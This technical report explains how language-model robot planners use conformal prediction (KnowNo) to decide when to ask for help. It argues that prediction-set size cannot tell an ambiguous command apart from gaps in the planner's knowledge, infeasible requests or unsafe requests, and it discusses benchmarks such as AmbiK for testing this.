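# Telling an ambiguous command from a planner's lack of knowledge when a robot asks for help

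## How a robot planner decides to ask for help

Language-instructed robots take orders in ordinary sentences. A planner (a large language model, or a vision-language model that also takes in camera images) proposes next steps for the robot and scores them. Other software turns the chosen step into movements of an arm or a base. Planners learn a great deal of everyday knowledge in training, but they sometimes produce wrong plans with high confidence, and people leave out details when they give orders. Engineers therefore build robots that can stop and ask a person for help.

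Whether a question helps depends on why the robot needs to ask it. If the user left out something that only the user knows, the robot should ask. If the user said enough and the planner lacks some ordinary knowledge, the question makes the person do the robot's job, and the person may not notice what depends on the answer. For some commands, no action is right because the robot cannot or should not do what the user wants.

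*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a procedure from Princeton University and Google DeepMind by which a robot decides whether to act or ask for help. The paper's opening example is a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the kitchen counter. Earlier language-model planners either never asked for help or relied on carefully written prompts to make them ask, and neither approach let the user set a success rate in advance.

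### From a command to scored options

KnowNo first has the planner write a multiple-choice question. The prompt contains a text description of the scene, the command and a few worked examples from other scenes, and the planner returns four possible next steps that differ in meaning. KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the order, labels the options A to E and prompts the planner for the letter of the correct one. The probabilities that the planner gives to each letter are the scores.

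In the conference version of the paper, Ren and colleagues give the bowl options scores of 0.44 for putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, 0.41 for putting the metal bowl in, 0.08 for dropping the plastic bowl in the recycling bin and 0.03 for sending the metal one to landfill. The choices also include an option for an unlisted action, because the planner may have left out the right step. If that option is correct, the person supplies the missing action.

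The planner scores the letter for each option rather than the whole sentence because a long sentence tends to score lower than a short one, whatever it means. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words). When Ren and colleagues tried the same procedure on sentence probabilities, the robot asked for help more often. The share of trials with a question rose from 18% to 32% when commands used odd names for objects, and from 79% to 100% when commands left the number of objects vague.

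### Setting the threshold

Language models can be badly miscalibrated, so an option with a score of 0.44 may not be right 44% of the time. KnowNo deals with this through conformal prediction, which uses labelled past cases, called the calibration set, to set a threshold so that the options kept include the right one at a chosen rate. For the calibration set, Ren and colleagues drew 400 scenarios at random from the kind of situation the robot would face and marked the correct letter in each. The labelling took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for tasks with several steps.

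Each calibration case gets a nonconformity score:

$$\kappa_i = 1 - \hat f(\tilde x_i)_{y_i}$$

Here $i$ numbers the cases from 1 to $N$ (400 in KnowNo), and $\tilde x_i$ is the text the planner receives in case $i$ (scene, command and the five options). The letter of the correct option is $y_i$, and $\hat f(\tilde x_i)_{y_i}$ is the probability the planner assigned to it. The score $\kappa_i$ is high when the planner assigned a low probability to the correct option.

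The user of the method picks a tolerated failure rate $\epsilon$, say 0.15. The threshold comes from a quantile of the scores:

$$\hat q = \text{the } \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil\text{-th smallest of } \kappa_1, \dots, \kappa_N$$

The brackets $\lceil\ \rceil$ mean rounding up. With 400 cases and $\epsilon = 0.15$, $\hat q$ is the 341st smallest score. In a new situation $\tilde x_{\text{test}}$ the robot keeps every option whose probability reaches $1-\hat q$:

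$$C(\tilde x_{\text{test}}) = \{\, y \in \{A, B, C, D, E\} : \hat f(\tilde x_{\text{test}})_y \ge 1 - \hat q \,\}$$

The prediction set $C$ contains the candidate actions that pass the threshold. In the bowl example, the threshold $1-\hat q$ is 0.21. Both microwave options pass it and the two bin options do not, so the set contains two options and the robot asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?" If only the plastic bowl option had passed, the robot would have put that bowl in the microwave without asking. The robot acts when the set contains exactly one option and otherwise asks a person for help, even if the set is empty.

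Two extensions let the method handle more realistic tasks. The first is for tasks with several steps, where the robot's early actions change what it faces later, so the steps are not independent cases. KnowNo treats the whole sequence as one case, scores it by the lowest probability the planner gave to any correct step, and applies the resulting threshold at every step. The second is for commands with several acceptable answers, such as "bring me a soda" when a Coke and a Sprite are on the table. KnowNo then calibrates on the acceptable option the planner scored highest, so the guarantee covers at least one acceptable option, and the set may leave out the others.

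### What the guarantee covers

Conformal prediction gives a bound on coverage, the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the right option:

$$P\big(y_{\text{test}} \in C(\tilde x_{\text{test}})\big) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

If the helper is truthful, this becomes a bound on how often the robot chooses correctly. The robot takes the right option if it is the only one in the set, and the helper picks it out if there are others. The plan fails only when the right option is not in the set.

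The bound holds however poor the planner's probabilities are. A bad planner gets a lower cut-off, so it keeps more options and asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced their usual model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, which was biased toward the letters D and E. On the kitchen tasks described below, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, above the 85% target, but the share of cases in which the robot asked a question rose from 67% to 86%. The kinds of command were the same, so the extra questions came from the planner. The claim that KnowNo keeps its sets as small as possible on average does require accurate probabilities.

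The formula as it stands averages over the draw of the calibration set too, and any particular 400 cases may be unlucky. KnowNo therefore calibrates at a stricter failure rate $\hat\epsilon$, which it chooses so that

$$1-\epsilon = \mathrm{Beta}^{-1}_{N+1-v,\,v}(\delta), \qquad v = \lfloor (N+1)\hat\epsilon \rfloor$$

where $\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}$ is the $\delta$-quantile of a Beta distribution with the two parameters shown, $\lfloor\ \rfloor$ means rounding down, and $\delta = 0.01$ is the accepted risk of a bad draw. For 400 cases and a promised failure rate of 15%, this works out at calibrating for about 11%.

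The remaining guarantee is still an average over cases like those in the calibration set, so it does not apply to any particular command or type of command. A robot with 85% coverage overall might do much better at fetching drinks and much worse with bowls. The guarantee also does not carry over to a household with different habits. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual assumption of independent, identically distributed data does not generally hold for agents that act over many steps. KnowNo's sequence-level scoring handles the dependence between steps, but the tasks must still come from the same distribution as those in the calibration set.

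The guarantee also assumes that the text description of the scene is right and that the robot can physically do what it has chosen. In the kitchen, the robot's movements succeeded only about 86% of the time, which is why 87% of plans were correct but only 76% of tasks were completed. The guarantee also depends on the helper answering faithfully, so it no longer holds if a distracted user says "metal" by mistake.

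Finally, coverage does not ensure that the robot asks when a command is ambiguous. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the user wanted "the soda" put in "the drawer", and there was a Coke, a Sprite and more than one drawer. The prediction set held only the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot did not ask. The user did mean that option, so the case counts as a success, but Ren and colleagues attribute the lack of a question to the model's bias towards top drawers. If the user had meant the middle drawer, the robot would have used the wrong one without asking.

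### What the experiments found

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with several other ways of deciding when to ask. The most similar, Simple Set, uses the same letter probabilities but adds them up, starting with the highest, until the total passes the desired success rate. Ensemble Set queries the planner 20 times with different examples in the prompt and counts how often each letter comes up. Two other methods prompt the model, one for a list of the options that might be correct and the other for a label of "certain" or "uncertain". A robot that never asks is the lowest baseline.

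In simulation, an arm moved coloured blocks and bowls around a table, with 200 trials for each method and setting. The commands had vague object names ("receptacle" for a bowl), vague numbers ("a few blocks") or vague positions ("next to the green bowl", where the user preferred one side without saying so). The target was 85% success. KnowNo came closest overall, and the other methods missed the target by more as the commands got vaguer. Ensemble Set did well at some settings, but it needed 20 times the computation and failed when none of the planner's 20 tries picked the right letter.

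In tests on real hardware, a robot arm sorted toy food by a user's partly stated tastes, in 50 trials with KnowNo and 50 with Simple Set. Other tests used a mobile robot in an office kitchen, where some commands required it to work out what a pronoun referred to. In one, an apple and a bottle of water were on the counter, and the robot was told "it is rotten" and asked to dispose of it. The kitchen commands also included the one about the bowl and the microwave.

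| Task | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Mean set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | – | 0 |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% of cases |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% of cases |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | – | 0 |

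The help rate is the share of cases (or steps) in which the robot asks for help. Asking raised the share of correct plans from 41% to 76% in the sorting task and from 62% to 87% in the kitchen. Ren and colleagues also tested a two-armed robot with only ambiguous commands. KnowNo asked for help in 92% of those cases, so the sets respond to real ambiguity.

Ren and colleagues summarize KnowNo's saving as 10–24% less human help than the baselines. The top of that range comes from simulation, with the vaguest commands and only at certain success levels; the introduction to the conference version gives 10–15%. On real robots, the saving is 14 percentage points over Simple Set, which is a fair comparison because Simple Set was tuned to produce equally many correct plans. But if we count whole sorting tasks instead of steps, the robot with KnowNo still asked for help at least once in 92% of them,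 compared with 100% for Simple Set. None of these numbers measures whether a question was worth asking, because the help rate counts needed and needless questions equally.

These results come from 2023 models and are best read as a starting point. Later work still uses the calibration. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies it to a vision-language model that checks a robot's candidate actions before the robot commits to one. *DROM* (2026), a system for robot manipulation, goes further and infers a cause from the size of the set. It takes an empty set to mean a request outside the robot's skills, a single option to mean certainty and a larger set to mean ambiguity. However, set size alone cannot reveal the cause. Newer models had not removed the underlying difficulty by late 2025. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a benchmark of agents that answer questions about their surroundings,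 found that the agents failed to recognise ambiguous or underspecified queries, and that larger models, better prompts and fine-tuning brought only superficial gains.

### Four situations behind a troublesome command

The two versions of the KnowNo paper use the bowl scene to describe different problems. In the preprint, the command is ambiguous and the robot should find out which bowl the user means. In the introduction to the conference version, the robot should ask which bowl is safe. Small changes to the scene are enough to produce either of these problems, or two others.

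A command is *ambiguous* when even a fully informed planner could not tell from the command and the scene what the user wants. If the metal bowl were replaced with a second plastic one, and one bowl held soup and the other rice, either could go in the microwave, and only the user would know which one should.

*Planner ignorance* means that the command and the scene determine the right action, but the planner lacks the knowledge or the reasoning to find it. The original scene is an example. Anyone who knows what metal does in a microwave will take the plastic bowl, so the 0.41 on the metal bowl reflects a gap in the planner's knowledge or reasoning. The plastic bowl is the right choice even if the user had the metal bowl in mind.

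A robot may also lack information because it has not seen part of the scene. For example, a mark on the underside of a bowl might show whether it is microwave-safe. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) separates such missing views from preferences that the user has not stated, and lets the robot choose between taking another look, asking and going ahead. A missing view counts as planner ignorance here because the scene contains the answer, which another camera angle can reveal. The robot cannot learn an unstated preference, such as whether the user wants soup or rice, by looking again.

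An *infeasible request* is one that this robot cannot carry out in this scene, for example because the microwave is on a shelf beyond the arm's reach. Feasibility depends on the robot as much as on the words. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the command "he looks tired, can you help him?" in a room with coffee and a coffee machine. For a cooking robot, the command clearly means to make coffee. A cleaning robot cannot carry it out, and a massage robot would have to ask for details.

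An *unsafe request* is one that would cause harm if carried out, however clearly the user words it. "Place the metal bowl in the microwave" is unambiguous, and the robot is able to do it. KnowNo's kitchen tests include commands labelled "unsafe", such as placing "the bowl" on the stove, but the method handles them like any other multiple-choice question. It adds no lettered choice for "this cannot be done" or "this should not be done". It has only the unlisted option and a helper who can halt the robot.

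### Aleatoric and epistemic

Much of the literature discusses these matters using two older terms from statistics. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what a model does not know, and more knowledge would reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the data themselves, and further training would not remove it. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) equates planner ignorance with epistemic uncertainty and ambiguity with aleatoric uncertainty for a practical reason, which is that the two call for different responses: a clarifying question (or no answer) for ambiguous input, and hedging, outside tools or a better model for missing knowledge.

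*Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) classifies uncertainty differently, reserving "aleatoric" for randomness in a changing environment, as when someone moves the bowls while the robot is planning. It treats ambiguity as a separate phenomenon that arises from the language or from how the language maps onto the scene. Ambiguity coincides with aleatoric uncertainty only when changes in the environment cause the ambiguity.

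Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, doubt that the division holds at all once a system can talk to its user. A robot can resolve its uncertainty between soup and rice by asking one question, so uncertainty that looked irreducible before the robot spoke is reducible, and therefore epistemic by the usual definition. They also cite measurements, mostly from outside robotics, in which estimates of the two kinds rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. They don't want to ban the terms, but they ask anyone who uses them to define them exactly and state what the estimate is for. For a kitchen robot, it is usually clearer to say whether the missing information lies with the user, in the scene, or in common knowledge the planner should have had.

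## Why the size of a prediction set does not show the cause

Two bowls are on a kitchen counter, one on the left and one on the right, and a user tells the robot to "place the bowl in the microwave". Depending on the bowls and the microwave, this command can be ambiguous, expose a gap in the planner's knowledge, or ask for something impossible or dangerous. Each row of the table lists the option probabilities for one situation. The second row uses the scores that Ren and colleagues reported for the plastic and metal bowls, and the other rows are illustrative. The cut-off is 0.21, as in their example.

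| Scene | Situation | Left bowl in | Right bowl in | Other three options together | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both plastic, soup on the left, rice on the right | Ambiguity | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.15 | Ask which food |
| Plastic on the left, metal on the right | Planner ignorance | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.15 | Heat the left bowl |
| Both plastic, microwave out of reach | Infeasible request | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.17 | Say that it can't |
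| Both metal | Unsafe request | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.17 | Refuse |

In every row, only the two microwave options pass the cut-off, so the robot asks "left or right?" all four times. The question helps only the user with soup and rice. In the last two scenes, neither answer leads to an action the robot should take.

Examining the probabilities more closely would not show the cause, because a planner could assign the same probabilities in all four scenes. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single probability distribution can represent randomness in the answer but not how far it is from the true distribution, and a planner's lack of knowledge is a gap of this kind.

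### Confident ignorance

A set with one option does not prove that the planner has the relevant knowledge either. A planner that does not connect metal with microwave fires might give the metal bowl 0.93 and the plastic one 0.04. Only the metal bowl enters the set, and the robot puts it in the microwave without asking. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) describes a similar mistake, in which a robot has to bake bread and its language model chooses a plastic tray without accounting for the risk that it may melt. A rule that treats a single option as certainty, like the one in DROM, would allow both actions.

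Calibration allows such mistakes. A guarantee of 85% coverage permits the prediction set to omit the right option in 15% of cases, and all of those cases can be confident errors. A cut-off low enough to include an option scored at 0.04 would catch this error, but the robot would then ask about many commands it already understands.

### A calibration with 19 cases

A small made-up calibration set shows how a planner's ignorance about one kind of task affects the others. It has 19 labelled cases and an error budget of 15%. The threshold is the 17th smallest nonconformity score (one minus the right option's probability), because (19 + 1) × 0.85 = 17. For simplicity, the example omits KnowNo's extra allowance for an unlucky calibration set.

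| | Number of cases | Scores at first | Scores after engineers fix the ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear commands | 12 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Ambiguous commands | 4 | 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.58 | 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.58 |
| Planner ignorance | 3 | 0.90, 0.92, 0.95 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 |
| 17th smallest score | | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Lowest probability kept | | 0.10 | 0.48 |

At first, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.10. Given a clear command, the planner scores its three main options 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08. The first two pass, so the robot asks a needless question even though the planner did well on this command. The threshold is this low because of three other cases, in which the planner gave the right option a probability of 0.10 or less.

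Suppose engineers teach the planner what it was missing in those three cases. The cut-off rises to 0.48, and the robot no longer asks the needless question. But when an ambiguous command produces two options with scores of 0.55 and 0.45, only the higher one passes. The robot would have asked for help before the fix, but now it acts without asking, and if the planner's probabilities are right, it does the wrong thing 45% of the time.

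The prediction set contains the right option in 17 of the 19 calibration cases both before and after the fix. The two misses were ignorance cases (0.92 and 0.95) before the fix, but afterward they are ambiguous cases (0.55 and 0.58), half of the ambiguous calibration cases. The coverage guarantee is as valid as before, since it limits only the total number of misses.

So a planner's ignorance in some cases changes what the robot does in all the others. If the planner knows little about microwaves, the robot may ask more often about drinks. An engineer who installs a better planner and recalibrates therefore can't assume that fewer questions are an improvement, because some of the lost questions may have been needed. In the example, a stricter budget of 10% would bring the useful question back, because the 18th score would set the cut-off at 0.45 and both readings of the ambiguous command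 would pass. Before the fix, the same budget would have lowered the cut-off to 0.08 and added a third option to the needless question.

### Noise and model error in one threshold

Sale, Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction*, derive this mixing for regression, where a model predicts a number instead of choosing an option. Let the true value be $Y = f(X) + \eta$, where $\eta$ is noise that no model can predict. The trained model $\hat f$ is off by $\delta(x) = f(x) - \hat f(x)$. The nonconformity score is the size of the prediction error, $|\eta + \delta(X)|$, and with plenty of calibration data the threshold $q$ satisfies

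$$\int P\big(|\eta + \delta(x)| \le q \,\big|\, X = x\big)\, dP_X(x) = 1-\epsilon$$

The integral averages over all inputs, weighting each by how often it occurs. The threshold $q$ depends only on noise if the model is perfect, and only on model error if the world has no noise. In general, both affect $q$ through the same average, and Sale and colleagues conclude that the threshold gives "no way to disentangle them".

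Sale and colleagues also describe when the width of a conformal interval suits each input. The basic method gives every input the same width, which is suitable if the noise and the model error are the same everywhere. If the noise varies, dividing each prediction error by an estimate of the local noise makes the width follow the noise, provided the estimate is right. They state this for a constant model error, but it holds exactly only when the model error is zero, because a constant error divided by varying noise also varies.

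When a planner chooses among options, its sets do vary in size under a single cut-off, because the option probabilities change from command to command. The size then depends on how the planner spreads its probability over the current options and on how badly it did across the whole calibration set. Neither factor shows why the probability is spread out. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that conformal prediction fixes the level of confidence in advance and fits the prediction to it, rather than measuring how uncertain a prediction is.

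Set size is also a crude measure. In *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) instead use each option's conformal p-value, which is calculated from the number of calibration cases with a score at least as bad. In the example, three of the 19 cases score at least as badly as the 0.12 option, so its p-value is (1 + 3)/20 = 0.20. In image classification, summaries of all the p-values often ranked inputs by uncertainty better than set size did, but they do not separate the causes, as Chau and colleagues acknowledge. All three cases in the example are ignorance cases. Once engineers fix them, the p-value falls to 0.05, the lowest possible value with 19 cases, although the command and its probabilities are the same.

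### Small sets and needless questions

KnowNo's prediction sets are guaranteed to be the smallest on average only if the planner's probabilities are the true ones. Ren and colleagues suggest that this may be approximately right for large language models. But if the command and the scene determine the right action, that action's true probability is 1. A planner with true probabilities would therefore give the plastic bowl 1.00 and the metal bowl 0, so it would know which bowl to use. The guarantee of smallest sets applies to a planner whose only uncertainty comes from ambiguity. If a planner gives the metal bowl 0.41, coverage still holds, but another method might achieve the same coverage with smaller sets.

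Small sets do not guarantee few questions, either, because the robot asks one question for any set with more than one option, whether it holds two or five. Suppose one method returns sets of 1, 1, 1 and 5 options for four commands, and another returns 1, 2, 2 and 2 for the same commands. The second method has the smaller average (1.75 against 2) but asks three questions where the first asks one. Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used a version of PaLM-2L that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The mean set size on the kitchen tasks fell from 2.22 to 1.86, mostly because there were fewer sets of three or four options, while the help rate stayed at 67%. This weakens the inference in *Introspective Planning*, where Liang and colleagues take minimal set size to suggest that a robot needs the least human intervention.

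Ren and colleagues left aiming directly for single-option sets to future work. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, designed a nonconformity score for this purpose and tested it on image classification and on multiple-choice questions for language models. It produced single-option sets more often than standard scores did, sometimes by over 20%, with little change in average set size. A robot using this score would probably ask for help less often, but it might skip questions it should ask, because a set with one option counts the same whether the options scored 0.55 and 0.45 or the command was clear. Liang and colleagues warn that a low help rate can mislead, because a good planner should ask whenever the instructions are ambiguous.

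### When the calibration labels are ambiguous

So far every calibration case has had a known right answer. For an ambiguous command, nobody knows the answer until the user gives it, and the people who label the cases may have to guess. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) studies cases labelled by several experts, where the majority decides. Conformal prediction then guarantees coverage of the majority's label, which can differ from the label an individual expert would give. On photographs of skin conditions, where dermatologists often disagree, sets calibrated for 72% coverage fell short by 10% on average when Stutz and colleagues checked them against the experts' own labels.

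The same could happen with the soup and the rice. If 11 of 20 people think the user means the soup and 9 think of the rice, the majority label is soup. A planner that gives soup 0.55 and rice 0.45 then gets a score of 0.45. If each person's answer counted, nine of the 20 scores would be 0.55 instead. Voting removes those higher scores, so the probability cut-off is too high and the robot asks too rarely about the commands that people disagree on.

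Stutz and colleagues propose Monte Carlo conformal prediction, which keeps the spread of expert opinion and draws several labels from it for each calibration case. This restores coverage of the labels that the experts would give. Whether those labels match the truth depends on the experts and on how one combines their opinions. The method also weakens the formal guarantee. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that averaging p-values over several labels doubles the error that the guarantee allows, so with a 15% error budget, only 70% coverage would be guaranteed. The paper shows that e-values, another measure of evidence against an option, restore the 85% guarantee.

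For a robot, labeling each case with what an actual user meant is safer. Ren and colleagues imagine collecting calibration data this way, with a person at home telling the robot what they truly intend. An engineer who labels 400 scenes alone will often write down the most likely reading, which has much the same effect as a majority vote.

Good labels make the coverage figure meaningful, but large prediction sets may still not identify the ambiguous cases. Hagos and Lundström (2025), in *Performance of Conformal Prediction in Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty*, tested this with eight image classifiers on four datasets. They compared the size of each image's prediction set with the number of different labels people had given the image. For the thresholding rule that KnowNo uses, the rank correlation ranged from about −0.01 to 0.41. Set size usually correlated much more strongly with the entropy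 of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. For ResNet18 on relabelled ImageNet photographs, the correlation was 0.32 with the number of human labels and 0.92 with the model's entropy.

These are photographs rather than commands, and a count of distinct labels is noisy, because one careless annotator out of 50 can add a label. But on the two datasets with full label counts, Hagos and Lundström got similar results when they used the spread of the labels instead. They also cite a proof that set size gives an upper bound on the true spread of labels. This means that heavy ambiguity requires large sets, but large sets can also occur with no ambiguity at all. As recently as March 2026, *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* noted that the link between set size and this kind of uncertainty "has not been formalised".

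According to that paper, set size should mainly reflect aleatoric uncertainty, because ordinary model probabilities do not represent ignorance separately. Ignorance still changes the planner's scores, however, as the 0.41 for the metal bowl shows.

### Theory that makes ignorance visible

To separate the causes, a method needs more than one list of probabilities per command. One approach uses *credal sets*, sets of probability distributions that are plausible according to the model. In an example from Javanmardi and colleagues, option A has a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, B between 0.3 and 0.4, and C at most 0.1. The set {A, B} then contains the right answer with probability at least 0.9 for this particular input, not just on average over many inputs.

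They prove that their method gives such per-input coverage with the smallest expected set size if every credal set contains the true distribution, an assumption they call unrealistic in practice. Without it, they prove the weaker result that per-input coverage reaches the target with high probability over the data. This result requires calibration data with the true distribution of labels for each case, which for a robot would mean knowing how often users mean each reading of each command. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) also uses credal sets to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, and its guarantee is slightly weaker than the standard one. In both methods, the information about ignorance is in the spread of the plausible distributions, not in the final prediction set, which is only a list of options.

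Another approach looks at how easily new evidence would change the model's predictions. KnowNo uses split conformal prediction, which computes a threshold without changing the planner. Full conformal prediction retrains the model on each candidate answer as if it were correct, then decides whether to keep that answer. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues, 2026) links the difference in set size between the two methods to epistemic uncertainty. It defines an option's *formability* as the increase in its probability after the model trains on that option as the answer.

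Suppose that instead of one planner there are many plausible ones, numbered by $\theta$, and that planner $\theta$ gives option $c$ the probability $p_\theta(c)$. Let $w_c$ be the average of these probabilities. If someone then says that $c$ is correct, Bayes' rule gives more weight to the planners that favoured it, and the new average is $\mathbb{E}[p_\theta(c)^2]/w_c$. The formability $\Phi_c$ is therefore

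$$\Phi_c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_\theta(c)^2]}{w_c} - w_c = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[p_\theta(c)]}{w_c}$$

Suppose two equally plausible planners give the plastic bowl probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for an average of 0.5. Training on "plastic" raises the average to 0.82, so the formability is 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32. If both planners instead give the soup 0.5, the average is also 0.5, but learning that this user meant soup does not change it, so the formability is 0. KnowNo would treat the bowl and the soup alike because it uses only the averages.

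The formula is exact for Bayesian training, which can only be approximated on a large neural network. Zargarbashi and colleagues report results on par with the best existing methods in many setups, including image classification and a network of linked documents, but they didn't test robots or language-model planners. The gap in set size also reflects both formability and the benefit of extra training data, which have opposite effects, so formability itself is the better measure.

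A more modest approach adjusts the sets without identifying a cause. Cruz Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025) note in *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* that conformal methods can be overconfident where data are sparse. They fit a Bayesian model to the nonconformity scores so that the prediction sets grow in those regions. Average coverage holds for any amount of calibration data, but coverage for each input holds only as the amount of data grows without limit. A robot using this method might ask for help more often in unfamiliar kitchens, but the extra options would look the same as those from an ambiguous command.

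### If every question gets an answer

As long as the helper answers correctly, KnowNo's success guarantee holds whether the doubt came from the user's words or from the planner. That guarantee may be enough when an expert operator watches one robot and its questions take little effort to answer. In that case, knowing the cause would mainly save the operator some time.

That condition is hard for a user at home to meet. Someone who hears "left or right?" may choose the metal bowl because it holds the soup, assuming the robot is only asking which food to heat. This honest answer is wrong because the planner needed a fact about metal, not a preference about lunch. If both bowls are metal, the user has to notice the danger and stop the robot, even though the question presents both bowls as acceptable. Liang and colleagues warn that a planner with weak reasoning can produce very broad sets that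 include unsafe options, so the planners that most need a careful user may also offer the worst options.

The objection also applies only when the robot asks a question. When a confident planner puts the metal bowl in the microwave, or the robot acts on a split of 0.55 to 0.45, the user gets no chance to answer.

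## Testing whether the robot asks for the right reason

The help rate counts both needed and needless questions, so an engineer needs test commands with a known right response. The engineer also has to know whether the detail missing from each command comes from the user, the scene or common knowledge.

### Commands that differ in one detail

The basic test item is a pair of commands in the same scene, worded almost alike, one ambiguous and one clear. If soup and rice are on the counter in two plastic bowls, "heat the bowl" is ambiguous and "heat the soup" is clear. The objects and the calibrated threshold are the same for both. A robot that asks about both commands, or about neither, is not responding to the ambiguity. Unrelated commands give weaker evidence, because the ambiguous ones may also involve longer plans or rarer objects, which could themselves lead the robot to ask more often.

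An engineer can also keep the words and change the scene. If a metal bowl replaces the bowl of rice, "put the bowl in the microwave" has only one right answer, although the wording is just as vague. The engineer can use pairs like this to detect planners that react to vague wording without checking the scene. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* attributes its agents' failures to relying on textual cues rather than visual evidence.

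Ding, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a related technique in *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*. Their "hard negatives" are clear commands that look ambiguous, such as one about "the chair by the window" in a room with several chairs. A detector that only counts chairs will make the robot ask a needless question.

For each command, the engineer then lists every valid action, not just the one the user wanted. The full list is needed to tell a good question from one that offers an irrelevant choice. Finally, the engineer labels the command with the correct response: act, ask (and about what), say that the task is impossible, or refuse. To cover all four responses, *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) extends pairs to quadruples, with a clear, an ambiguous, an infeasible and an unsafe instruction for each task. In the kitchen, the infeasible instruction might be "put the soup in the oven" where there is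 no oven, and the unsafe one "put the metal bowl in the microwave".

Deleting a detail from a command does not always create a need for a question. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) makes half the tasks in a simulated household underspecified by removing the object or the destination, which gives commands such as "put a mug somewhere". The tasks are labeled by whether a detail was deleted, but a person who says "somewhere" may not care where the mug goes, in which case the robot should just put it down. After editing a command, the engineer should check that the remaining choices differ in a way that matters to the user.

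### AmbiK's thousand pairs

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL, is the largest set of such pairs for kitchen robots in this report, with 1,000 pairs in text form. In one pair, the robot has to make coffee and pour it "into a ceramic mug" in one version and "into a mug" in the other, and the scene has both a ceramic and a glass mug. Each pair comes with a list of the objects in the scene, a plan for each version, a clarifying question with its answer, and keywords for what the user intends.

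AmbiK defines an instruction as ambiguous if at least one step of the plan leaves several possible choices in the given environment and a wrong choice may have undesirable consequences. Its scenes contain an average of 22.8 objects, compared with three or four in KnowNo, and its plans average 7.4 steps. Ivanova and colleagues sort the ambiguous tasks into three types by the knowledge that would settle the choice.

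*Preferences* make up 42% of the pairs. In one example, only the user can say whether the chopped vegetables should go in the large or the small mixing bowl. *Common-sense knowledge* accounts for 42.5%. One such task is to crack two eggs into a blender in a kitchen that has both chicken and goose eggs, and the user means chicken eggs. *Safety* accounts for the remaining 15.5%. In one of these tasks, the robot must choose a plate for buffalo wings, and any microwave-safe plate will do.

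The robot should ask about every preference, because people's wishes vary and the robot cannot predict them. It should seldom ask about the other two types. Ivanova and colleagues base this on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and leave out what both already know. Someone who asks for a salad doesn't add that the vegetables need washing, but would have to say so if they wanted them unwashed. Obvious questions are more tolerable when they concern safety.

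The claim about "every preference" holds under AmbiK's test conditions, where the robot remembers nothing from earlier conversations. A robot that has brought the same person coffee for a month may know which mug to use. Even without memory, some of the choices seem too trivial to ask about. When Derner reused AmbiK's preference pairs, he dropped those that offered a choice between interchangeable tableware, reasoning that a sensible assistant would pick one and act. After this and other screening, 171 of about 420 pairs remained.

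The shares of the three ambiguity types also don't show how often each occurs in real kitchens. Ivanova and colleagues had the language model Mistral write a clear task for each scene and ChatGPT write three ambiguous versions, one per type. Annotators then chose one version, looking at the safety version first and the preference version last because good safety examples were hardest to collect.

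### Ambiguous words or missing knowledge

By the definitions used here, most of AmbiK's common-sense and safety tasks are cases of planner ignorance. In the annotator instructions printed in their preprint, Ivanova and colleagues count a task as ambiguous if it would raise questions from a human, *or* if it might not be obvious to a robot that lacks human knowledge of the world. The second condition describes planner ignorance rather than ambiguity.

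There is a case for using one word for both an ambiguous command and a planner's lack of knowledge. "Crack two eggs into the blender" doesn't specify the kind of egg, so a linguist could reasonably call it underspecified. Someone writing a benchmark also can't predict what knowledge each future planner will have.

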